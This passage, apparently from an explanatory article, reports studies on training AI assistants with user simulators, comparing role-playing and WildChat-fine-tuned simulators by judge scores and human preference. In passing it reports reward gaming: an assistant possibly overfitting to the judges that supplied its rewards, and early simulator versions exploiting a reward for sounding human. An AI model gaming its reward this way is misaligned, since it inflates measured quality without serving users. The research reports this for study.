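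To test this, the researchers trained assistants from the same 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, changing only the user simulator. The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Others began with a real person's opening message, and some of these also took on a personality, such as that of an impatient user. The last was a model of the same size, fine-tuned to write the user's side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with OpenAI's models. Two judge models scored each conversation, which lasted up to five turns.

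The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Each participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns, chose the better reply each time, and continued the conversation from it. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

| Assistant's training | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | Wins against the untrained assistant, judged by people |
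|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| With the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| With the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

*Scores are the judge models' ratings out of 100. The role-playing simulator is the simplest version.*

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people showed no clear preference for it over the untrained assistant. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate was 46.5% to 54.9%, which includes 50%. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator in 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator. Both confidence intervals were entirely above 50%.

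Testing with a second simulator gave the right ranking but exaggerated the gains. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained on role-play still scored 12 points more than the untrained one. The judges that scored the test had also supplied the rewards during training, so the assistant may have been overfitted to them as well as to its simulator. Developers who can't afford a study with people should probably change both the simulator and the judge before testing.

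The fine-tuned simulator's advantage also depended on the task. On WildBench, a test built from real requests and scored by other judges, it had its largest advantage in creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that their prompted simulator helped in mathematics but did harm in editing. What counts as a good edit depends much more on what the user wants than the correct answer to an equation, which is the same for every user.

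The study trained only one assistant for each combination of simulator and model size, so the confidence intervals cover differences between participants but not between training runs. The same ranking of simulators appeared on WildBench with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, which makes a lucky run a less likely explanation. In the human test, after the first turn, each assistant often had to continue from a reply that the other had written. The test therefore measured how well the assistants handled a shared conversation rather than one entirely their own.

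### Sounding human and being useful

A more convincing user simulator isn't necessarily better for training. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a simulator to write messages that a judge model couldn't distinguish from a real user's. They asked 360 people to pick the human message from a pair. In chats, people picked the simulator's message as the human one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that had only been fine-tuned. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the trained simulator may have exaggerated what people expect a human to sound like. The researchers had already limited the reward for seeming more human than the real user, because early versions exploited it.

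They did not train assistants with these simulators, so the effect on assistants is unknown, and the WildChat experiments suggest caution about assuming a benefit. In those experiments, simulators that were closer to people in message length, meaning and when they stopped generally produced better assistants, but matching people's word length or capitalisation had no clear connection with the results. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator helped significantly, but enlarging a role-playing one did not.

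The WildChat study's single-turn assistant, trained on recorded histories, took less compute to train because each rollout was only one reply. On WildBench, it beat all the assistants trained with role-playing simulators, winning 57% to 63% of comparisons, and was level with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator (49.3%). As mentioned earlier, WildBench may underrate the multi-turn assistants. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the single-turn assistant. The researchers didn't include the single-turn assistant in the test with people, and they trained no assistant with DPO. Their study shows that people can benefit from online training with a realistic simulator, but it doesn't show that they would prefer the resulting assistant to one trained directly on the recorded conversations.
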